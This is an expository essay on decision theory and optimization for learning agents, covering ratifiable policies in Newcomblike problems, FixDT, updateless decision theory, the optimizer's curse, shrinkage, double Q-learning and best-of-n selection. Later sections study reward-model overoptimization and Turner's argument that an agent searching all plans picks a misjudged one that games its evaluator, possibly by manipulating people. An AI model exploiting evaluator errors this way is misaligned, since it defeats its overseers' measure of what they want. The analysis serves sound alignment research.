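Learning agents can face such problems without reasoning about themselves. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), define a Newcomblike decision process as a decision problem in which the rewards and the next situation may depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. In their example, a trial in which a self-driving car drives carefully on random days might show that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys. But once people know that such cars always drive carefully, they may cut the cars off, making journeys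 much longer.

The authors study value-based learners, such as Q-learning systems, which mostly take the action with the highest estimated value. Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the true expected reward, counting later rewards, for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. A policy is ratifiable if, in every situation, it gives positive probability only to actions in

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\; q_\pi(a \mid s).$$

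In other words, every action the policy might choose is still among the best, given that the agent follows that policy.

Bell and colleagues prove that these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. The result requires that a learner's probability of taking an action with the highest estimate approach 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If a learner converged to a policy that sometimes took a worse action, the better action would eventually have a higher estimate and the learner would switch to it, which contradicts the assumption that its policy had converged.

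They also use Kakutani's theorem to show that every continuous problem has a ratifiable policy. A problem is continuous if a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the outcomes. They expect many real problems to be continuous. For instance, someone who estimates an agent's policy by watching samples of its behaviour will respond gradually as the policy changes.

This version of Newcomb's problem shows how much less a ratifiable policy can earn than the best policy. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy one-boxes. One-boxing earns 10 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. Two-boxing always earns 5 more than one-boxing would.

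| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, two-boxing is better by 5, so the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that starts by one-boxing gets 15 whenever it tries two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, which lowers the value of both actions, but two-boxing still has the higher value. The learner ends up getting 5, although it could have had 10 by continuing to one-box.

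In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, as in Garrabrant's variant with the $100 payment, the predictor knows the policy but not which action will be drawn from it. In most other versions, the predictor foresees the actual choice with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that this makes it an ordinary decision problem, because the reward depends on the action alone. A learner that tried both options would discover that one-boxing pays more. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, whose choices can look random to others even though anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities.

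The loss can be much larger. In another of their problems, the first action always yields 1 more than the second, but both payoffs are reduced by $100(p - 1/2)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the first action. The optimal policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy takes it every time and averages −24.

A learner that stops exploring only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it keeps taking are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, whether that action is one-boxing in Newcomb's problem or taking the $5 bill in the five-and-ten problem. Continuing to explore therefore rules out the mistake about the $10 bill, but also the better policy in Newcomb's problem.

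Other researchers have usually found that learners that assign values to whole policies converge to the best of the policies they consider. Bell and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which an agent learns to predict its reward from a description of its policy. This would avoid the problem in principle, but they do not know how practical it would be. They still expect value-based methods to be part of any realistic solution, because these methods are well developed and most real environments depend only partly on the policy.

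*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It describes an agent for simple repeated choices, including Newcomb-like ones, that allows that none of its hypotheses may be exactly right. The agent considers a range of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by its lowest expected reward within that range.

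### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except when it explores, never does this because it always strongly favours one city. It goes to that city until the city's estimated value falls below the other's, then switches, and later switches back. Even if it spends half of its time in each city, it almost never escapes, because Death knows which city it currently favours.

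A softmax learner, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability, can mix more evenly. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly it mixes, and the rule approaches argmax as the temperature falls. To test such learners, Bell and colleagues changed the payoffs so that meeting Death in Aleppo brings 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $10 - 5q$ in Aleppo and $10q$ in Damascus. These are equal when $q$ is 2/3, so the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. This policy is also the best available, with an average payoff of 6.67.

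In their simulations, the temperature in round $n$ was $n^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ meant slower cooling. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, since a learner that always went there would value it at about 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.025. Near 0.5, where the success rate changed abruptly, they used steps of 0.005 and ran 510,000 simulations for each value. The learners reliably found the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

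Slow cooling doesn't always make a softmax learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, and proved that softmax learners almost surely never converge in it. Its only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. Near that policy, an action becomes more rewarding as the agent takes it more often, so any small imbalance grows. Further away, each action is most rewarding when the agent mostly takes the next one in a cycle, so the learner keeps moving from one action to another.

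They conjecture the same about a more natural game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the agent, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages −3. In the five softmax runs they plotted, the learner didn't settle. In five runs of an ε-greedy learner that explored 1% of the time, it switched between moves in longer and longer cycles, so even the share of rounds in which it had played rock didn't appear to converge. These runs fit the conjecture, but a few finite runs can't rule out that the learners would eventually settle.

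### Several stable answers

Some problems have more than one ratifiable policy, and a learner may settle on a bad one. In a coordination game by Bell and colleagues, the agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each choose $a$ or $b$. Each gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $p$, choosing $a$ has an expected value of $2p$ and choosing $b$ has an expected value of $1-p$.

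There are three ratifiable policies: always choosing $a$, always choosing $b$, and choosing $a$ with probability 1/3. The mixture is unstable, because if $p$ rises slightly above 1/3, $a$ becomes better and the agent moves towards it. A learner that starts by choosing $a$ 10% of the time values $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0.9, so it moves towards $b$ and ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Exploring doesn't correct this, because the opponent usually chooses $b$ when the agent tries $a$.

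Mixing can also do harm in such games. In a game where any match between the players' two possible moves is worth 1, an agent that considers both moves equally good may pick one at random. If the other player independently does the same, they match only half the time. *Asymptotic Decision Theory* uses a game like this to argue against an earlier proposal to smooth the argmax, which would have made the agent mix equally.

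The best action can also depend on what an agent predicts about its own later choice. In an example from Schwarz's blog collection *Posts on: Decision Theory*, a person can go through a left door to a box with $7, or through a right door to a room with a black box and a white box. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever of the two she thinks the person would take, and nothing in the other. Someone who is sure which of the two they would take expects $10 from the right door. But someone who thinks they would be equally likely to take either, whatever the psychologist predicted, expects only $5 there and should go left.

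### Choosing among beliefs that would come true

When each of several predictions would come true if an agent made it, the agent could pick the one whose outcome it likes best. Demski's post *FixDT* describes a decision theory based on this idea. Garrabrant coined the name, which is short for "fixed-point decision theory". The post begins with Harry Potter, who can walk through a wall to a hidden railway platform if he expects to, but not otherwise. Either belief would be accurate once he held it, and he should adopt the one that gets him to his train.

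An agent of this kind starts with a function $f$ instead of a fixed set of probabilities. For each probability distribution $P$ that the agent might adopt, $f(P)$ is the distribution that would be accurate if it did. The agent then follows two rules:

1. It adopts only a distribution for which $f(P) = P$, so that its beliefs do not refute themselves.
2. Among those, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

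The first rule may be impossible to follow if $f$ jumps. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if the agent gives it a probability below 1/2. Any probability below 1/2 makes the sentence true, so the accurate probability would be 1, while any other probability makes it false, so the accurate probability would be 0. *FixDT* avoids this by requiring $f$ to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point under the usual conditions. The function can still fall steeply near 1/2, but it has to pass through the values in between.

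Demski also wanted to do without a separate list of actions. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot strongly expects it to, the robot can control the motor by choosing what to believe about it. In the coordination game, such an agent would adopt the belief that both players choose $a$. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent does what it predicts, it can get 10 by adopting the belief that it will one-box. This policy isn't ratifiable, because one-boxing isn't the best action given that prediction, but FixDT requires only that the prediction be accurate.

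The main difficulty is learning $f$, because the agent only sees what happens after the belief it adopts, not what would have happened after another. Suppose a good belief and a bad belief would each come true if adopted, but one of the agent's hypotheses wrongly implies that only the bad one would. If the agent adopts the bad belief, the true and false hypotheses imply the same outcome, so the agent's observations can't favour the true one. Demski compares this to the conditional bets that nobody settles.

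Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. Suppose that when the robot expects its motor to turn on with probability $x$, the motor actually turns on with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt[3]{2x-1}.$$

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the robot expects the motor to turn on 60% of the time, the motor turns on about 79% of the time, so experience pushes the robot's expectation towards 1. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are attractive in this sense, and the one at 1/2 is repulsive. If the formula has a cube instead of a cube root, a robot that expects 60% finds that the motor turns on only 50.4% of the time. Experience then pushes its expectation towards 1/2, and it never learns to control the motor.

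Demski suspects that agents can learn attractive fixed points but not repulsive ones, and finds this disappointing because the repulsive ones may be much better. A designer could make the good fixed points attractive by building motors that shift the robot's expectations towards good outcomes. But the motors would then make part of the decision, and Demski thinks the designer might as well let them pick the best action in the ordinary way.

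A reviewer of the post didn't see what was wrong with settling for attractive fixed points. The reviewer sketched an agent that watches two systems without knowing which one it controls and which one is a fair coin. With the cube-root formula, the agent should learn from the history which system follows its expectations. With the cube formula, there is only one fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose between. This sketch covers one small example, and Demski likewise presents his pessimism as informal reasoning.

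### Two copies that must act differently

An agent that compares actions one at a time may fail to coordinate with its own copies. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), found a simple case. Someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Without communicating, each chooses A or B. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

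Copy 1 could conclude that, whichever option it chooses, copy 2 will choose the same one because it runs the same program. Then both options look worthless. Or copy 1 could conclude that copy 2 will choose the opposite. Then A and B both look worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

The original UDT maximised over actions, and Wei Dai fixed the problem by maximising over policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives both rules. If $M$ is the agent's estimate of the probability of a history $E$, and $U(E)$ is the utility of that history, the original rule responds to an input $X$ with

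$$\underset{Y}{\arg\max} \sum_E M(X, Y, E)\,U(E),$$

where $Y$ runs over the possible outputs. The revised rule, UDT 1.1, first finds

$$f^* = \underset{f}{\arg\max} \sum_E M(f, E)\,U(E),$$

where $f$ runs over functions that assign an output to every input. It then responds to $X$ with $f^*(X)$.

In the example there are four such functions. Two give the same output for both numbers and earn nothing. The other two, "A for 1 and B for 2" and "B for 1 and A for 2", earn $10 per copy. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they pick the same function. If they pick "A for 1 and B for 2", copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

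Some readers argued that the original rule can also succeed if its estimates already imply that the other copy will choose differently, with copy 1 favouring A and copy 2 favouring B. The objection was that the designer has then worked out the right strategy and put it into the estimates. The revised rule finds the strategy by itself, though only for agents with the same code and goals. Wei Dai doubted that the same kind of reasoning would always lead agents with different goals to a good and fair outcome.

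Maximising over policies also solves some problems where the choices have to match. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that sees a coin flip and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice after the opposite flip. An agent following the original rule may take the $10 if it expects that it would have done so after the opposite flip. With the revised rule, the agent compares whole policies and takes the $20 after either flip.

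### Whether a rational choice must be ratifiable

Philosophers discussed ratifiability as a principle of rationality long before anyone applied it to learning systems. Under this principle, an agent should choose an act only if the act still looks best once the agent has taken its own choice into account. Someone who decides on Aleppo and immediately sees a good reason to stay in Damascus doesn't seem to have finished thinking. But in Newcomb's problem, the principle supports two-boxing, and one-boxers see two-boxers' smaller reward as evidence against the principle.

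The philosopher Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent has some probability of choosing each act and shifts probability towards the act that currently has the higher expected utility. In Death in Damascus, a CDT agent with an 80% probability of staying values staying at 2 and fleeing at 8, so it becomes less likely to stay. If it shifts slowly enough, it approaches 50%, where staying and fleeing are both worth 5 and it has no reason to shift further. Armendt applies this model to Death in Damascus and similar problems, and argues that unstable decisions are interesting but not a difficulty for CDT.

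Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that both CDT and EDT face fatal counterexamples. Under their alternative, functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. If Death predicts that procedure perfectly and the agent can't randomise, both outputs have a value of 0, so the agent is indifferent between the cities and has no reason to keep changing its mind.

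Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* gives a case where the principle looks demanding. Two players each choose option 1 or option 2. Each gets 2 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. The players are perfect duplicates in a deterministic world and know it, so their choices must match. Option 2 seems right, because matching on it gives each player 1 and matching on option 1 gives nothing. But a player who is sure the other will choose option 2 would gain by switching to option 1. The ratifiable policy is to choose option 2 two-thirds of the time, which the players can't follow without separate sources of randomness.

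Schwarz has assumed that defenders of CDT should accept ratifiability, and that an agent with no ratifiable act should remain in a stable state of indecision. But he notes that some problems have no such state, and he isn't sure what to say about them. Death in Damascus is one such problem if Death goes to Damascus whenever the agent's probability of staying there is at least 1/2, and to Aleppo otherwise. Whatever the probability, one city is certainly safe, so the agent always has a reason to shift towards it. Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply because Death's response is discontinuous at 1/2. Schwarz wonders whether such cases also justify relaxing ratifiability when a ratifiable act does exist.

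Skyrms's model is also relevant to whether an EDT agent would one-box after thinking carefully. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey had argued that it wouldn't. They reasoned that the predictor's forecast can be linked to the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows those, its choice is no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains why Skyrms found this argument inconclusive. Let $g$ be the probability that the million is there given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is there given two-boxing. With the usual payoffs, an EDT agent prefers one box when $g$ is above 0.001, because the expected gain from the million then exceeds the extra $1,000. Skyrms assumed that $g$ shrinks to 0 as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

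$g$ is large for an undecided agent, so it leans towards one-boxing. As it becomes more certain of one-boxing, $g$ falls, and once $g$ drops below 0.001 the agent leans back towards two-boxing. It therefore gets stuck where $g$ is exactly 0.001, almost certain that it will take one box. An agent that starts out almost certain of two-boxing becomes fully certain of it, so the result of deliberation depends on the agent's initial prediction.

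Huttegger objects that Skyrms tied the loss of the correlation to certainty about the choice, since an agent can fully understand its own beliefs and desires and still be undecided. In Huttegger's model, $g$ shrinks as deliberation continues, whatever the agent is leaning towards, and doesn't grow back. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but $g$ eventually falls below 0.001, so the agent ends up two-boxing from almost any starting point. Huttegger thinks EDT and CDT still conflict after deliberation when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its decisions.

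## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

An agent that never predicts its own actions can still go wrong, because its predictions about the rest of the world contain errors. An option may have the highest estimate because it is good, because its estimate is too high, or both, so the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is right on average.

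Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ the agent's estimate of it. The estimates are unbiased, so the average error $\hat v_i - v_i$ is 0 for each option. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is really best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\geq\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_j \;\geq\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

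The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than $j$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side averages 0, so the agent's disappointment, on the left-hand side, averages at least 0. The disappointment averages more than 0 if the errors sometimes give another option a higher estimate than $j$.

The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are. Suppose every option is really worth 0 and the errors in the estimates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest estimate is then the largest error.

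| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The average grows slowly with the number of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on cautious ways of choosing among a language model's answers, cites the classical result that the average for $n$ options stays below $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ and gradually approaches it.

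The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because errors then change the ranking less often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. If the spacing equals the standard deviation of the errors, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. At twice that spacing, it picks the best option 92% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a mistake in the original simulation understated the disappointment as 0.22 and 0.05.

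Shared errors also reduce the effect. Suppose two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates have the same error, as when two plans for an oil field rely on the same guess of how much oil it holds, the average error is 0. For an agent that minimises costs, the bias makes the lowest estimate too low, as *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) notes.

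### An example with 100 options

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its estimate of each value has an independent error drawn from the same distribution, so the estimates have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages about 3.55.

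The true values and the errors vary equally, so on average half of a high estimate is true value and half is error. The chosen option is therefore worth about 1.77. In general, if the true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ and the errors have variance $s^2$, then

$$E[v \mid \hat v] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\hat v - \mu).$$

Choosing the option with the highest estimate is still the right decision here. A random option would be worth 0 on average, and no other way of using these estimates would average more than 1.77. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) also makes the point that the estimate is too optimistic but the choice is still right.

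*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes several quantities that people measure in this situation. The best of the 100 options is worth 2.51 on average, so in this example:

- The winning estimate exceeds the true value of the chosen option by 1.77.
- It exceeds the true value of the best option by 1.04.
- The agent loses 0.74 by not picking the best option. This loss, the regret, depends only on which option the agent picks, not on its estimate.

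The inflated estimate does harm when the agent uses it for more than choosing among the options, such as deciding whether to take any of them. If the agent must give up 2.5 to take an option, it expects a net gain of 1.05 from the one with the highest estimate and takes it, but it loses 0.73 on average.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the agent believed about the options before estimating them. The formula above does this by pulling each estimate towards the prior mean, which is called shrinkage. In the example, shrinkage multiplies every estimate by 1/2, so the winning estimate falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which is correct on average.

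Shrinkage works because an option's shrunken estimate is its expected true value given all the raw estimates. Those raw estimates already determine which option wins, so learning that an option won adds no information about it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to online experiments at Meta. A 2026 paper with the same title simulated 10,000 experiments and kept only those whose results passed a threshold. The raw estimates of the effects in those experiments were too high on average, while the shrunken estimates were unbiased regardless of the threshold.

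When some estimates are more precise than others, shrinkage can also change the choice. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1:

| Option | Estimate | Variance of error | Multiplied by | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An agent that takes the estimates at face value picks B, although A is worth 1 more in expectation.

These corrections work only if the agent's prior is right. In the example with 100 options, an agent that thinks the true values have a variance of 4 multiplies each estimate by 0.8 and values the winner at 2.84, which is still 1.06 too high. An agent that thinks the variance is 0.25 multiplies each estimate by 0.2 and values the winner at 0.71, which is 1.06 too low. Both still pick the same option, because they shrink every estimate by the same factor. But a wrong prior can change the choice between A and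 B. An agent with a prior variance of 16 values A at 1.97 and B at 2.4, so it picks B.

Ben-Haim asks where an agent would get the necessary probabilities. Mudd and colleagues also warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. They propose adding shrinkage factors specific to each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

An agent with many similar options can estimate the prior from the spread of its own results. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the instructions given to a language model, does this for a series of live tests. Adopting the winner of each round appeared to produce a total gain of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The noise in the tests was larger than the estimated spread of the true effects, so the correction moved a typical result more than halfway to the average.

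### How the error compounds over time

Gelman considers an agent that will face one of several situations and then choose between two options. To value the whole plan, the agent takes the higher estimate in each situation and averages these maxima. Each maximum tends to be too high, and averaging over many situations cancels random errors but not this bias.

Planning over time nests one maximum inside another. In Q-learning, for example, each update uses the highest $Q$-value in the next state. If that value is too high, the error carries over into the new estimate, and the next maximum adds to it.

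Suppose no action ever brings a reward, so all the true values are 0. Each situation offers ten actions that lead to the same next situation, and each estimate has an independent standard normal error. The agent counts a reward one step later as worth $\gamma$ times as much. If $B$ is the average overestimate in the next situation, the overestimate one step earlier is $1.54 + \gamma B$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, working backwards from the last step gives 1.54, then 2.92, then 4.17, and eventually

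$$\frac{1.54}{1 - 0.9} = 15.4.$$

Errors ten times smaller would still produce an overestimate of 1.54. The bias is larger in situations with more actions or noisier estimates, so it can lead the agent to favour them. If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent's choices wouldn't change.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this problem in 1993. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which learns two separate sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action in the next situation and the other to estimate that action's value. The second set's errors didn't affect the choice, so they don't favour the chosen action.

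This double estimator needs no prior. In the example with 100 options, a second, independent estimate of the winner averages 1.77, the same as its true value. But the method needs more data. If the agent has to split its data in half, the errors in each half have variance 2, and the option it picks is worth only about 1.45 on average. The method also tends to undervalue the best available action, because the action it evaluates isn't always the best one.

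### Picking the best of n answers

Best-of-$n$ selection has the same structure, since the system returns the highest-scoring of a language model's $n$ answers. The evaluator is usually a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If its errors were normally distributed and didn't depend on answer quality, a larger $n$ would increase the disappointment but also improve the answers.

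Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that quality can instead rise and then fall. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the 100,000 comparisons that the gold model labelled. They then picked answers with the smaller evaluators and measured the answers' quality with the gold model.

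They describe the strength of selection by its KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the distribution of answers from the model's original one. For best-of-n this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score was well described by

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where unselected answers have a score of 0, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to 0 at twice that distance. The team chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. Larger evaluators had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

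Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality. They mainly suspect that strong selection leads to answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data, and that the evaluator's scores are less reliable for such answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of training data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest evaluator, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for $M$.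 The square root therefore fits that evaluator's results only slightly better than $\log M$ does, but the gains from more data clearly diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues picked the best $n$ by looking at the gold scores, which a designer normally can't do.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality may also fall because very large errors are too common. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The evaluator adds an independent error to each value. A good answer needs an error of 4 to score 5, and a bad one needs an error of 5. With standard normal errors, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so an answer that scores 5 is almost certainly good.

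A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme values much more probability. For the Cauchy distribution, an error of 4 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 5, and an error of 99 is hardly more likely than an error of 100. The Laplace distribution is in between, with a constant ratio of 2.7 for errors one unit apart. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is good.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 100 |
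|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy | 71% | 60% | 50.5% |

As $n$ grows, the winning score rises. With Cauchy errors, the winner eventually becomes no better than a random answer.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for true values within a fixed range and errors that don't depend on them. With normal errors, the quality of the best-of-$n$ answer keeps improving as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average of unselected answers. In the paper's simulations with moderately or very heavy tails, quality always began to fall before $n$ reached 512. With slightly heavy tails, it was still rising at 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A designer therefore can't assume that a larger $n$ is safe just because quality has risen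 up to the current one.

Designers often try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being more useful than the original model. But the reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors.

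Heavy tails in the true values have the opposite effect. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about choosing between causes, Gavin says argmax is much less bad in that case. If a few options are far better than the rest, modest errors are less likely to make a worse option look better than them.

### Wrong answers with more variable scores

Quality can fall even with normal errors if the errors are larger for bad answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider problems whose answers are either correct or wrong. Correct answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have scores with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers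 vary more, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at about

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 1, $n^*$ is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A small change in the evaluator can therefore greatly change how many answers a system can safely sample.

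Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem, sampling 10,000 answers for each. Correct answers had higher average scores, but with most evaluators the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The researchers also tried a rule that stops sampling early. It fits two bell curves to the scores so far, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and stops once the number of answers reaches the estimated $n^*$, but never before the 32nd. With one evaluator that was especially prone to this failure, the rule improved accuracy on problems where more sampling did harm, but not on those where more sampling helped.

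Gui and colleagues looked for the problem in public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 evaluators and five tasks. In six of the 65 evaluator-task combinations, all on the same programming task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at $n = 2$ and was 5.9 percentage points lower by $n = 32$. With three other evaluators, picking the top-scoring answer was worse from the start than picking at random, and at $n = 32$ its accuracy was 7.6 to 17.1 points below that of a random answer.

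They correct for this by capping $n$. They used half of the data for each combination to choose the cap and the other half to measure its effect, which avoids the optimizer's curse in the same way as the double estimator. Compared with always using 32 answers, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points on average across all combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. The method requires knowing which answers in the test data are correct. An ordinary measure of how well the evaluator ranks answers was about as good as their new measure at predicting where a cap would help.

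A softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ answers at random but gives higher-scoring answers better odds, did about as well as the cap. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that plain best-of-n is preferable when the evaluator is perfect, but an intermediate amount of randomness is best when it is imperfect.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead estimates how the top scores are distributed for each prompt and uses this to decide how cautious the selection should be. The method doesn't need known correct answers, but the scores alone may not be enough to tell whether the top answers are good. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where a cap would help, though they didn't test *Best-of-Tails* itself.

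## Searching for the plan with the highest score

Random errors that follow a normal distribution do limited damage even in a very large search. Among 10²⁰ equally good options, the highest estimate is less than 10 standard deviations too high on average. But an evaluator can also make systematic errors. A feature may raise a plan's score whatever the plan is worth, and a search that tries enough plans will find that feature. Image classifiers have this weakness. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier was 99% sure that it showed a tabby cat. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

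The fixes for random error work less well here. Scoring the plan again gives the same wrong score. A second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two evaluators trained on similar data may make the same ones. Shrinkage is unreliable too, because a wide search will find plans whose errors are larger than the agent assumes.

Suppose an agent that wants diamonds plans 20 steps ahead and has 10 possible actions at each step, so it has 10²⁰ possible plans. The best plan produces 1,000 diamonds, and the evaluator correctly gives it a score of 1,000. But one plan in a trillion gets a score of a million and produces no diamonds. If the agent considers five plans at random, the chance that they include one of these misjudged plans is five in a trillion. If it considers every plan, it finds 100 million of them and carries one out.

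### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this rules out a whole family of designs. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and plans in the real world can include almost anything, such as manipulating people or building other machines.
2. An agent that takes the argmax over all plans needs a score for every one of them.
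3. Nobody will build an evaluator that is accurate on all of them.
4. Some worthless plans will therefore score higher than any good plan.
5. The argmax picks one of those.

Step 4 doesn't strictly follow from step 3. The argmax returns the plan with the highest score, which needn't be the most overestimated plan, so an evaluator could make many mistakes and still rank a good plan first. Turner considers this very unlikely when a capable agent does the searching. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand such an agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter than the agent.

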